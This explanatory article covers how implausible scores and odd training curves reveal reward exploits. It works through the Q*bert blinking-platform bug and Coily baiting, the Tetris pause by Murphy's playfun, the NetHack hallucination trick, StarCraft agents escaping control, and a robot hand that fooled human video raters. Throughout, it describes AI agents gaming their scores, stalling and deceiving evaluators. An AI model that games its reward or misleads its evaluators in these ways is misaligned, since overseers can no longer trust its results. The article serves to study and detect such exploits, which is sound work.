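# Implausible scores and odd training curves as clues to reward exploits

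## What an anomalous score is and what it can reveal

A reward exploit is behaviour that earns a high score through a flaw in the scoring, the simulator or the game, without doing the intended task. Researchers also call it reward hacking or specification gaming, and it turns up wherever a computer improves something by trial and error, guided by a score. In one well-known case, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe this case in *Specification gaming* and mention a list of around 60 similar behaviours.

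The people who run such experiments rarely watch more than a small fraction of what their programs do. Mostly they see a score, or a graph of it over time. They noticed some exploits because the score was too high, was perfect too early, or rose when it should have stayed flat. They found others only when somebody watched a video. It can be hard to establish whether the score or a video revealed a given exploit.

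### How training raises a score

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards for its actions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. The goal is to raise the total reward over one attempt, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, often with later rewards counting slightly less. Based only on this total, the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, so that actions that led to a large total become more likely.

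Artificial evolution starts with a population of candidates, which may be programs, robot bodies or circuits. A fitness function scores each candidate. The algorithm copies the candidates with the highest scores, makes small random changes to the copies, and repeats the cycle over many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes an example with a legged robot. Researchers measure how far each controller walks the robot before it falls, breed the controllers that went farthest, and hope that their offspring go farther. Some experiments have no explicit fitness function. Instead, digital organisms compete for processor time or memory, and those that copy themselves fastest come to fill the population, so the replication rate serves as the score.

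A score is the number that training or selection raises, such as reward or fitness. The evaluator is the code, simulator or test that computes the score. The training curve is a plot of the score against training time or generations.

### Why an optimizer finds the flaws

An evaluator nearly always measures a proxy for what its designer wants. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the true goal r* and the proxy r̃. The proxy is misspecified if it doesn't rank outputs in the same order as r*. The survey defines reward hacking as optimization that keeps shifting probability towards outputs with a high r̃ while r* falls. Early in training, r̃ and r* tend to rise together, because better attempts usually score higher. Stronger optimization then leads to unusual outputs that were rare in the data used to build the evaluator, and for these outputs the proxy stops tracking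 the goal.

A gap between r̃ and r* does not guarantee an exploit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) acknowledges that for some tasks a single number can put the candidates in exactly the right order. An exploit requires both a mistake in the score and an optimizer able to take advantage of it, and then an error that was rare at the outset can become common. Suppose that one candidate program in 10,000 happens to trigger a bug that gives it full marks, and that a program with full marks gets twice as many copies per generation as its rivals. A tester who tried a hundred programs at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding the bug. Under selection, the odds that a program triggers the bug double every generation, rising from 1:9,999 at the start to roughly 16,000:10,000 after fourteen generations, which is more than half the population.

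A flaw in an evaluator can stay harmless for years, until a better optimizer exploits it. Krakovna and colleagues argue that when a task's specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, so the poorer one ends up closer to what the designer wanted. They treat simulator bugs the same way, as cases where the designer has made a false assumption about the simulated physics, usually without realizing it.

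Auditing training environments in advance can miss flaws. Before training *Avalon-M1* (2026), a reinforcement-learning system, its developers audited the environments in which it would learn, but they still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some fixes repaired broken tasks, such as problems with no problem statement, rather than closing exploits. Other environments leaked the answer, in one case through the stored history of the code that the system had to repair.

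### Three kinds of anomaly

An anomaly flag is a number or curve that makes someone suspect an exploit before seeing the behaviour. There are three kinds, and an invented example illustrates each.

Sometimes a score is better than the known limit for legitimate performance. For example, a simulated delivery robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second needs at least 50 seconds to cover a 100-metre course. If the log shows 31 seconds, we can tell without watching the run that the robot left the course, the clock is wrong, or the simulator let the robot move in a way its motors could not produce.

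A sudden jump, or a perfect score that comes too early, is weaker evidence. For example, an evolving program might have to read dates in many formats and face 200 test cases. For 300 generations the best candidate passes about 80 of them, and in the next generation one candidate passes all 200. A program that is learning the task should improve gradually, one format after another, whereas a trick that fools the test can work on every case at once. But real learning can also jump, when one missing step unlocks everything after it. The shape of the curve also depends on what the researcher plots. The best score in the population jumps as soon as one candidate finds the trick, while the average lags behind until copies of that candidate have spread.

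A training curve can also be anomalous because it moves in the wrong direction or at the wrong speed. If a researcher blanks out a simulated car's camera as a control and trains the car to steer anyway, its score should stay at chance. Instead it climbs, perhaps because the car always starts in the same spot and a memorised series of turns is enough. No single score need look odd, since a car with a working camera might reach the same score in an afternoon. The researcher can detect the anomaly only by comparing the curve with the one they expected. A curve that climbs much too slowly may also point to a fault in the set-up.

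This division overlaps with the taxonomy in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), which lists anomalous reward patterns, sudden reward spikes and impossible scores as signs of reward tampering. Reward tampering is a narrower term than reward exploit. It means directly manipulating the reward signal or the machinery that computes it, so it does not include a robot flipping a Lego block.

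### From the flag to the confirmation

An anomalous score only raises a suspicion. Confirming an exploit means finding out how the agent earned the score, whether by watching a video, reading the code or running a further test. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from the dungeon game NetHack, in which Martin Klissarov's team trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier methods had often failed, so the team was surprised when the new agent reached a 40 per cent success rate. When they analysed the records of play, they found that it had stayed on the first level, where it hunted and ate a monster called the yellow mold. Eating the mold makes the player's character hallucinate, so that the monsters it sees change appearance at random. Eventually one would look like the Oracle, and if it was next to the agent, the evaluator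 recorded a success.

This discovery began with an anomalous score, which the team noticed before anyone watched the behaviour. Dharna and colleagues report the surprise before the inspection, but they do not write that the team inspected the records because they distrusted the score. That motive is a small inference, and the team may have just been curious about a good result.

A picture-first discovery starts from seeing the behaviour, on screen, in a video or in a drawing. The same collection has a clear example from StarCraft II, a war game in which researchers were training teams of agents to win small battles. Jakob Foerster, one of those researchers, recalls that the rewards were going up and that the team took this for ordinary progress. When they looked at what the agents were doing, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled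 them. The game's built-in computer player then took over the units and fought rather well. The training curve had not looked suspicious, and there was little reason why it should have, because a competent player really was winning the battles.

Something similar happens more gradually when the evaluator is a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the learned reward may keep rising while people's true preference levels off or falls. This looks like success on the training curve, and detecting the discrepancy requires a second measurement, such as fresh human ratings.

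Video can also mislead human evaluators. In a 2017 experiment, people judged from video whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold it. The flaw was the single camera angle, so the team added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

Some well-known accounts fit neither label. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. According to the 2016 blog post that Dharna and colleagues quote, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. That score may not have been what revealed the exploit, because the quoted passage reports the score and the circling together without indicating which the researchers noticed first. A score 20 per cent above human level is also not suspicious in itself,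 since much of the field was trying to beat people at games.

### What a flag is measured against

The score of 40 per cent on the Oracle task was strange only given how earlier agents had performed. Flagging a score as anomalous requires an expectation to compare it with, and some expectations are much more reliable than others.

The firmest limits on a plausible score come from physics and from rules. A robot cannot cover 100 metres faster than its top speed allows, and a game with ten coins worth one point each cannot legitimately yield fourteen points. Past records are less reliable limits, since research aims to break them. Machines lost a poker contest against professionals in 2015, but in 2017 the program Libratus won a similar one against leading professionals. Its margin was real, though its co-creator Noam Brown recalled people telling the team that they "literally did not believe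 it was possible" to win by that much. The known difficulty of a task is even less reliable, because it is often one researcher's feeling for how long a problem should take.

Even a calculated upper limit can be wrong. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual optics experiments at random and reported any that produced a certain kind of entanglement, a quantum link between particles of light. He gave it two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons with three possible joint states, and concluded that the combined system could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later the program had found a state with 10. This was impossible by Krenn's calculation, and a bug in the simulator would have been a reasonable guess. He understood the result after some days of discussion with Anton Zeilinger, his doctoral adviser. He had assumed that each crystal would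 produce one pair. In the program's arrangement, either the first crystal produced all the photons or the second did, with both possibilities in superposition, and this difference in origin supplied the extra dimension. The technique dated back to an experiment from the early 1990s that Krenn did not know about.

Flagging a score as anomalous is a false alarm if the result turns out to be genuine. Krenn's number fits this description, although he recalls thinking the result was impossible and does not mention suspecting a cheat. His case also shows why an anomalous score must be checked even when the limit it exceeds looks firm, because the number alone was not enough to tell whether the simulator or the arithmetic was wrong.

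### The collection behind the older cases

Many of the older stories come from a single article, published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. Its three organisers, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and selected from them to make what they call a "greatest hits" collection, so its case counts may not be representative. The article contains 32 anecdotes representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author, so the accounts come from the people who ran the experiments. Not all of the anecdotes describe exploits. Two of the four groups cover mistaken fitness functions and bugs in software or hardware, and the other two cover legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations and parallels with biology.

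In Software Engineering Daily's *Digital Evolution* (2018), an interview with all three organisers, Misevic explains that they collected recollections instead of searching the literature because papers report what worked and leave out whatever went wrong in month five of a two-year project. Researchers shared those stories in lab meetings and over beers, where, Clune says, nobody checked them and one could not always tell whether they had been exaggerated. He dates the anecdote that first prompted the idea for the collection to about ten years before the interview, and several of the experiments in it go back to the 1990s.

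The article is presented as a written, fact-checked record, and it is a much better source than later retellings. Lehman and colleagues also ask readers to allow for hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome obvious once someone has explained it, and they argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. That seems fair about surprise, but over ten or twenty years a scientist might easily forget a smaller detail, such as whether a graph or a video came first, while remembering the trick itself perfectly well.

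*AI Finds A Way* is the sequel, with Lehman and Clune again among the authors. It extends the method to reinforcement learning and language models and contains 26 anecdotes. The scientists involved recount 16 of them for the first time. The rest come from interviews, papers and blog posts, sometimes with further details from the researchers.

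## Q*bert: a score near one million

One of the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected also appears in a research paper with a full table of scores, so we can check how far the exploit could be detected from the scores alone. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play eight Atari 2600 video games. One was Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and the level ends when every cube has changed. Enemies chase the player, including a purple, spring-like creature called Coily.

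### A simple algorithm from the 1970s

The three researchers, at the University of Freiburg, were testing a form of artificial evolution called an evolution strategy, not looking for bugs. In 2017 a team at OpenAI had shown that an evolution strategy could compete with reinforcement learning on Atari games. The Freiburg team wanted to know whether this required OpenAI's specialised version or a basic evolution strategy from the 1970s would do as well.

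The player in their experiment is a network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, which together form a vector θ. It takes in four recent screens, shrunk and turned grey, and picks a joystick movement. Training repeats four steps:

1. Make 798 offspring by adding random noise to the current network. Offspring i is θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a vector of random numbers and σ sets the size of the change.
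2. Let each offspring play one episode and record its score.
3. Rank the offspring by score and keep the best 50.
4. Move the network towards those 50. The new network is θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀), where ε₁ is the noise that produced the best offspring.

The weight wᵢ is proportional to log(50.5) − log(i), which gives first place about 8 per cent of the total weight, second place about 7 per cent and fiftieth place about 0.02 per cent. Because the weight depends only on rank, an offspring that wins by 900,000 points moves the network no further than one that wins by ten. A gap that would startle a person reading the log therefore has no special effect on training.

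Each run used 400 processors for ten hours. One processor tested the current network while the other 399 handled two offspring each, for a total of 798. An episode could last at most 25,000 decisions, one every four frames, which is 100,000 frames or about 28 minutes of play. The team trained three runs per game and then let the final network from each run play 30 test episodes. Each test episode began with a different wait of up to 30 steps, because the emulator, the software that imitates the old console, responds to the same actions in exactly the same way.

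### The blinking platforms

In one solution, the agent completes the first level and then keeps jumping from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms blink and the score rises quickly, to nearly a million points by the end of the episode, but the game does not move on to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this an in-game bug and say they do not know what causes it.

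The researchers' label attributes the fault to the game rather than the emulator. In a discussion started by mckafka99 (2018) on AtariAge, a forum for Atari enthusiasts, one player failed to reproduce the trick and wondered whether the emulator was to blame. Four weeks later another player, gsampson35, reported that the trick had been found, and later described a video of it on a real console. The player has to follow the agent's route, pause for a split second when the level ends, and then move. This is only one player's report, but it supports the researchers' label.

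In 2020 a poster called ChildOfCv suggested a possible cause in a second thread, which LS650 (2018) had started. ChildOfCv pointed out that the game stores the countdown for the end-of-level bonus right after the horizontal positions of its moving objects. If Coily ended up one row below the pyramid, the game would keep writing his position over the countdown, so the countdown would never reach zero and the level would never end. ChildOfCv had not tested this and presented it as a theory.

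According to the BBC's _AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game_, nobody was believed to have found these tricks before. However, at least two forum members remembered seeing something like the blinking platforms years earlier. One of them, FujiSkunk, had run into the bug fairly often but did not recall noticing any extra points. If these memories are right, players saw the glitch long before anyone noticed the unusual score, but they are weak evidence because they surfaced after the news broke.

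### What the average hides

For the run that found the bug, the table of results lists a score of 263,242 ± 433,050, the mean and standard deviation over the 30 test episodes. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also mention that 22 of the 30 episodes scored low. These figures are enough for an estimate of the other eight. Suppose that every low episode scored L and every high one H. The mean then gives

(22L + 8H) / 30 = 263,242

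and the standard deviation gives

(H − L) × √(8/30 × 22/30 × 30/29) ≈ 0.450 × (H − L) = 433,050.

The second equation gives H − L ≈ 963,000, and substituting this into the first gives L ≈ 6,500 and H ≈ 969,000. The factor 30/29 is the usual correction for a small sample. Without it, L ≈ 2,100 and H ≈ 981,000. The low episodes surely varied, so neither pair is exact, but both values of H are consistent with the researchers' "close to 1 million".

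On this estimate, no episode scored near the published average of 263,242. The spread was a clue, because when scores cannot fall below zero, a standard deviation larger than the mean usually indicates that a few episodes earned most of the points. A table of medians would not have shown the exploit, since the median falls among the 22 low episodes.

The other two runs used the same algorithm and settings, differing only by chance, and scored 16,673 ± 6 and 5,137 ± 4,094. The eight high episodes scored almost 60 times as much as the better of these runs, but from a typical start, the network that had found the bug played worse than that run's network. Earlier in training, at the checkpoint labeled one hour, each of the three networks had earned exactly the same score in all 30 of its test episodes.

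A large spread is poor evidence of cheating, though. In the same table, the best run on Breakout, a bat-and-ball game, scored 105.7 ± 158. That network had learned a legitimate strategy of knocking a hole in the wall of bricks and sending the ball through it, but the strategy worked from only some starts. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) also lists a large spread, 87,793 ± 104,612, for an agent called MEME on the game Bank Heist. A spread of this size is a reason to check the individual results, which may turn out to be legitimate.

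The training curve probably looked strange as well. The researchers tested the current network twice per iteration and smoothed the curves before publishing them. If the network triggered the bug as often during training as in the final test, it would have done so in neither test 54 per cent of the time, in one test 39 per cent of the time, and in both 7 per cent of the time. Late in training, the unsmoothed curve would then have jumped between a few thousand points, about half a million and nearly a million, which would have been hard for anyone following it to overlook.

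### Luring Coily over the edge

The same algorithm found a second exploit in Q*bert. The agent collects some points on the first level and then stops trying to finish it. It waits until Coily is right next to it, then jumps off the pyramid. Coily follows and dies, which earns the agent points, and the agent repeats this.

The two accounts differ on whether the agent loses a life when it jumps. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that it does, but that it earns enough points for killing the enemy to gain a new one. Lehman and colleagues write that the game does not count the jump as a lost life, and that this turned out to be a known bug. Chrabaszcz and Hutter also co-wrote the Lehman article, so its version may be a correction. FujiSkunk, describing the trick on mckafka99's thread, likewise says that the death "won't count against you" and that the method works every time.

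The disagreement affects where the flaw lies. If the agent loses a life by jumping and earns it back with the points, it is playing within the rules, and the flaw is that the game awards so many points for killing Coily. If the agent doesn't lose a life, it is relying on a programming error.

The baiting run's score probably would not have stood out, but this is an inference because neither account gives that score. If the run was one of the other two in the table, it averaged at most 16,673 points, below the best earlier machine score. It may not be in the table, since the team also trained networks with parent groups larger and smaller than 50. The length of the episodes might have been a better clue than the score. An agent that repeats this cycle can use up all 25,000 decisions without leaving the first level, and a reader could see that from a log of levels completed, without any video.

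### Whether the score or the video came first

Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not say whether they first noticed the score of nearly a million or the blinking platforms. The list of contributions in their introduction mentions the bug together with "unprecedented high scores", which hints that they noticed the score first. But their discussion of the exploits opens with a visual inspection of the solutions, and they published a video of test episodes from all eight games, so they may have routinely watched every game and found the bug that way.

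The interviews also do not establish whether the score led the researchers to the exploit. Alphr's _AI learns to cheat at Q*bert_ quotes a statement they gave to The Register, a technology news site. They explained that the network first had to learn, through many small improvements, to almost complete the first level. They suspected that one offspring then happened to trigger the bug, ranked first and received the highest weight. That moved the network slightly towards the bug, so more of the next offspring triggered it. The statement describes how the algorithm reached the exploit, not how the researchers discovered it. The BBC report and the article by Lehman and colleagues do not cover this either, so any count of number-first discoveries has to leave this case undetermined.

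Someone still had to watch the network play to confirm the exploit. A reader could tell from the scores that the network did extremely well from a few starts, as the Breakout network did, but not that the game had stopped advancing.

### Implausible compared with what?

A score near one million was extraordinary for a machine in early 2018. Lehman and colleagues put the earlier best at around 24,000, so the eight high episodes scored about 40 times as much. OpenAI's evolution strategy, the closest comparison, had scored 147.5 on this game after an hour of training, slightly less than random play.

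Human records give a different impression. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, looked up the world records for 58 Atari games and found one of 2,400,000 for Q*bert. Researchers normally compared their agents with a much weaker human score, 13,455 in this game, which Toromanoff and colleagues regard as a beginner's level. The usual formula is

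normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random).

The published average of 263,242 is about 1,980 per cent of human performance if the beginner is the baseline, and 11 per cent if the record holder is.

However, the record is too high a limit for judging a 28-minute episode because, as Toromanoff and colleagues point out, people set Atari records over several hours of play. In its good episodes, the agent scored fast enough to pass 2,400,000 points in about 70 minutes. Its pace was therefore more suspicious than its total, but record lists give only totals.

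Later agents soon made such scores look less odd. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero and compared it with two earlier agents, Ape-X and R2D2, in episodes of up to 30 minutes. *Agent57* (2020) adds results for the agent of that name and for a variant of R2D2. The table lists these agents' Q*bert scores alongside the others.

| Player | Score |
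|---|---|
| OpenAI's evolution strategy after one hour | 147.5 |
| Random play | 164 |
| Human beginner | 13,455 |
| Best machine score before the exploit | about 24,000 |
| MuZero | 72,276 |
| Run with the blinking-platform bug, average | 263,242 |
| Ape-X | 302,391 |
| R2D2 | 408,850 |
| Agent57 | 580,328 |
| R2D2 variant | 777,071 |
| Run with the blinking-platform bug, eight high episodes (estimate) | about 970,000 |
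| Human world record, July 2019 | 2,400,000 |

By 2020, an average of several hundred thousand points was no longer remarkable, and Ape-X had a higher average than the run with the bug. A researcher would have been right to distrust a score near one million in early 2018, but two years later the same score would have looked like a modest advance. The later averages also don't show how the agents earned their points, and some agents may have found another endless loop.

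### Endless points in other games

Other Atari games have similar loopholes. A player on the AtariAge forum mentioned a glitch in the treasure room of Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, that lets people run the score up to all nines. *First return, then explore* (2020), which describes an algorithm called Go-Explore, also notes that the game's score rolls over when it passes one million. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on Atari games, recorded this as a reward of minus one million. No earlier agent had come close to scoring enough to trigger this bug in Montezuma's Revenge. After its developers fixed the bug, Go-Explore beat the human record of 1.2 million.

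An agent can repeat a loop endlessly without scoring high, just as it can pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. Toromanoff and colleagues found agents that soon settled into a loop worth a few points at a time and stayed in it for the rest of training. In Bank Heist, a bonus reappears whenever the player changes level, so the agent collected the same one repeatedly until time ran out. They saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action and three other games. The Bank Heist agent never reached a good score, so a check for implausibly high scores would have missed it. A training curve that flattens early might arouse suspicion, but it would be weak evidence because so many agents simply stop improving.

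### How Atari testing has changed

Toromanoff and colleagues proposed a stricter set of rules for testing Atari agents, called SABER. Several of the rules came from recommendations Marlos Machado and colleagues published in 2018. One of these, sticky actions, makes the emulator repeat the agent's previous action with a probability of one in four, which disrupts memorised sequences of moves. The blinking-platform exploit failed from 22 of 30 starts even without sticky actions. They would probably have made the exploit rarer, and training might never have settled on it.

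SABER also extends the usual time limit to 100 hours, and an episode stops early only if the agent goes five minutes without a reward. If the blinking platforms kept giving points at the same rate for 100 hours, the score would reach around 210 million, nearly 90 times the human record and far too high to mistake for a modest advance. But play without an exploit can also continue indefinitely. The agent that Toromanoff and colleagues tested was still gaining points after 100 hours in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids. They recorded these scores as infinite, and counted them as 200 per cent of the human record when averaging across games.

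A time limit caps the score an agent can reach, which makes anomalies easier to spot. Toromanoff and colleagues rejected a published Atlantis score of 2,311,815 as almost certainly wrong because, they argued, no agent could earn that much in 30 minutes. They didn't need video of the game to judge this. MuZero's later score of 1,674,767 under the same limit is consistent with their judgement. The rejected score was probably a reporting mistake rather than an exploit, but the same reasoning would work equally well for an exploit.

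They also describe a training curve that wrongly suggested the agent was failing. In the game Asterix, their agent's score climbed to one million and then collapsed to random values between zero and one million. The agent was playing almost perfectly, but the emulator subtracted a million points each time the score counter rolled over. They recommend watching for very large negative rewards, since none of the 61 games they tested has a genuine reward below −1,000.

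Researchers have adopted these rules unevenly. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) measures agents against human world records and caps the normalized scores. The MuZero team published a few months after Toromanoff and colleagues but kept the 30-minute limit and the beginner's score.

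## Tetris: an agent that paused before losing

An agent can also exploit a game by stalling, even if this doesn't raise its score. In one often-cited case, a program playing Tetris paused the game just before it would have lost and never resumed it. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes this program and its results on several games for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a 1980s home console. Tom Murphy published the paper on 1 April at SIGBOVIK, a conference for humorous research, but he says the work is real.

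His system has two parts. Learnfun infers what counts as progress from a short recording of a person playing, and Playfun searches for button presses that produce more of it. Playfun is a planner that tries out moves in an emulator before choosing one. It adjusts how often it tries particular button sequences during a run, but it does not improve by playing Tetris thousands of times, so there was no training curve to inspect.

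### How learnfun infers progress

The NES has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Games usually keep values such as the score, the level and the player's position at fixed addresses. Learnfun looks for bytes that go up during the recording, on the assumption that winning always makes some number rise. It ignores the picture and the sound.

One byte is often not enough. In Super Mario Bros., for example, the level number drops from 4 back to 1 when the player enters a new world. Murphy therefore uses lexicographic orderings, which compare lists of bytes by the first byte that differs, as a dictionary orders words by their letters. An ordering is valid when M₁ ≤ M₂ ≤ … ≤ Mₙ, where Mᵢ is the memory at the i-th sampled frame of the recording. Under a valid ordering, memory never decreases from one sampled frame to the next.

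Suppose that a recording contains four snapshots of three bytes:

| Snapshot | World | Level | Position in the music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Learnfun starts with an empty list and adds one byte at a time. A byte qualifies if it never falls between neighbouring snapshots that are tied on every byte already in the list, and rises between at least one such pair. At first only the world byte qualifies, because the other two each fall somewhere. It leaves snapshots 1 and 2 tied, as well as 3 and 4. The level byte rises in the first pair and stays the same in the second, so Learnfun adds it next. Only snapshots 3 and 4 are still tied, and the music byte rises from 5 to 6 between them, so it goes last. The finished ordering is ⟨world, level, music⟩. Music has nothing to do with winning, but when the world and level don't change,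 the ordering counts a rise in the music byte as progress.

Learnfun builds 50 orderings from the whole recording and others from parts of it or from widely spaced frames, then gives each one a weight. To compute the weight, it ranks the distinct values that the ordering took during the recording, starting from zero, and divides each rank by the number of values. The weight is the result for the last frame minus the result for the first, here 3/4 − 0 = 0.75, or zero if the difference is negative. An ordering that climbs steadily from the first frame to the last gets a weight close to 1. A frame counter climbs this way, so the method rates it as an almost ideal measure of progress.

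Murphy had also made a mistake in the weighting code that gave orderings credit for starting high. He spent weeks adjusting the search before he found the mistake by writing out the formula for the paper. Before that, Mario tended to get stuck on a ledge with four coins until time ran out.

### How playfun chooses its moves

An emulated NES always responds to the same inputs in the same way, and playfun can save its state and return to it. The program keeps 40 "futures", sequences of button presses lasting between about one and thirteen seconds. It builds them mostly from ten-frame pieces of the human recording. Then it repeats these steps:

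1. Take the first ten frames of each future as a candidate move, adding random pieces if there are fewer than 40.
2. Play each candidate from the current state, and try out all the futures from the point it reaches.
3. Score each candidate by how far the weighted orderings rise in the futures that go well.
4. Commit to the best candidate, replace the worst futures and extend the rest at random.

On Murphy's desktop computer, a thousand frames of output, or about 17 seconds of play, took roughly an hour.

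During development, the input sequence "press no buttons" sometimes gained so much weight that every future consisted of doing nothing. Murphy attributes this to frame counters and the music position, which improve some of the orderings while the player stands still. He capped the weights and kept some futures completely random, but the cap did not stop the program from pausing. Many NES games begin only after the player presses start, so the button was in the human recordings and playfun could press it at any time.

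### A low score and a pause

Playfun spent several seconds going in and out of the Tetris menus, then stacked the pieces in a way that Murphy calls worse than random. It cleared no lines. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused and did not unpause. Murphy does not mention how long he let it run after that.

He suggests that playfun dropped pieces carelessly because the game gives a few points for placing one. *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained* says instead that placing a piece without completing a line earns nothing in itself, but pushing it down quickly earns up to one point per row. Under either rule, hurrying raised the score a little.

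The rules also limit the program's score. With no completed lines, the pieces can fill at most nine of the ten squares in each of the 20 visible rows, plus another 20 squares above the screen. That makes 200 squares, or 50 four-square pieces. A quick drop normally earns at most 19 points, so the total cannot have passed 950. Clearing four lines at once on the lowest level earns 1,200. A check for implausibly high scores would not have flagged this run, whereas the endless scoring in Q*bert produced a score near one million.

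Murphy's account of the pause includes details visible in the recorded play, such as the flickering menus and the untidy stack, but mentions no number that made him suspicious. As far as the record shows, he first noticed the pause by watching the agent play.

### Why pausing paid

Murphy does not explain the Tetris pause, but he explains a similar one in the game Bubble Bobble. On its last life, playfun paused whenever the situation looked bad. It once paused for about a thousand frames, then resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession. Murphy thinks paused states probably counted as modest progress because memory values such as the music position kept advancing.

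The same explanation very likely applies to Tetris. Murphy's graph of the orderings learned from his Tetris recording includes what appear to be frame counters, which rise smoothly from beginning to end. It is an inference that these counters keep running during a pause, since some games have both frame counters that do and frame counters that stop. Data Crystal's *Super C (NES)/RAM map*, a list of memory addresses for another NES game, includes one of each.

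A comment in *Wireheading :)*, an early discussion of Murphy's work on the forum LessWrong, explains why the two games ended differently. In Bubble Bobble, every paused step gave playfun another chance to discard bad futures and draw new ones, and eventually it drew a good one. In Tetris, every future that resumed the game soon ended in defeat, so staying paused remained the best option.

### What a log would have shown

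Someone with only a log could still have detected the stall. Data Crystal's *Tetris (NES):RAM map* gives the addresses of the score, the number of completed lines, the number of pieces dealt and the buttons pressed. During the pause, the score would have stayed at some value below 950 and the line count at zero, no new pieces would have arrived, and the episode would never have ended.

Playfun's measure of progress would probably have kept rising during the pause. The map also lists a two-byte timer that counts frames. If it runs during a pause, it can climb for 65,536 frames, about 18 minutes of game time, before it returns to zero. At Murphy's speed, playfun would have needed almost three days of computing to get that far. A curve that rises while nothing happens in the game is an anomaly, but a reader can see that only by plotting it beside the game's score.

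The five-minute rule from the Atari tests, applied to the Tetris score, would have caught the pause. It would have stopped the run 18,000 frames after the last points, which is about 18 hours at Murphy's speed. Toromanoff and colleagues introduced the rule partly because an emulator bug sometimes froze games such as BattleZone, where even 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. They found such bugs by chance. The rule might never have stopped the Tetris run if it had tracked playfun's inferred progress instead of the score, because the counters would have kept producing small gains. A stall check therefore works best on a number the program isn't optimizing.

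*VideoGameBench* (2025), which tests AI models on popular video games, uses a stricter check and ends a run when exactly the same screen lasts for more than 100 steps. Software can run this check unattended. However, playfun's helpful pause in Bubble Bobble lasted about a thousand frames, or about 100 of its ten-frame steps, which is right at the limit. A longer limit is less likely to cut off useful waiting but wastes more computing time.

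A frozen score also does not show why the game has stopped. In BattleZone, the emulator was the cause. In Tetris, the file of button presses that playfun saves would have confirmed the exploit without any video, because it would show a press of the start button and no later press that resumed the game.

Murphy could have tested the orderings even earlier by pausing the game for a few seconds and noting which bytes rose. Removing those bytes from the orderings would have eliminated the reward for waiting. A simpler remedy is to ban the start button, which pauses the game, but Murphy was reluctant to do so because he wanted a general method that used as little knowledge of each game as possible. *GameWorld* (2026), another set of game tests for AI models, gives its Tetris player eight actions, none of which pauses the game.

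A trained agent can also drag out play while its results look excellent. Mohan (2025), in *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, trained a simulated tennis player with reinforcement learning. The agent received a reward of 1 or more for winning a point, about −1 for losing one, and 0.05 for each shot that kept the rally going. The final agent won at least 98 per cent of its matches against evenly matched opponents. The win rate did not reveal a problem, but an analysis of the agent's tactics showed that it concentrated on avoiding errors and prolonging rallies instead of attacking.

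### How the story changed

Murphy ends the Tetris passage of his paper with a joke that shaped later versions of the story, "the only winning move is not to play". The line comes from the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a computer reaches that conclusion about nuclear war. Read on its own, the joke suggests that the program understood defeat and decided to avoid it.

Stuart Armstrong's list *Examples of AI's behaving badly* reduces the case to one sentence, in which an algorithm pauses the game "to never lose at Tetris". The sentence describes the pause accurately, but it adds a purpose and omits the planner and the inferred measure of progress. Victoria Krakovna's post *Specification gaming examples in AI* introduced a larger collection and used reinforcement learning and artificial evolution as its main illustrations, neither of which Playfun used. A copy of that collection, *Specification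 Gaming Examples*, names the "PlayFun algorithm" in its entries on Bubble Bobble and an ice hockey game, though it describes the program as dying "deliberately" in Bubble Bobble.

By 2018 the story had reached the games press. Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* credits Murphy but reports that he used high scores to teach AI programs, although the game's score was only one of the many numbers in memory that learnfun could pick up. The article also says that the AI paused Tetris to keep itself from ever losing. Other retellings add that the program "learned" to pause, which can easily suggest a learning agent with instructions not to lose.

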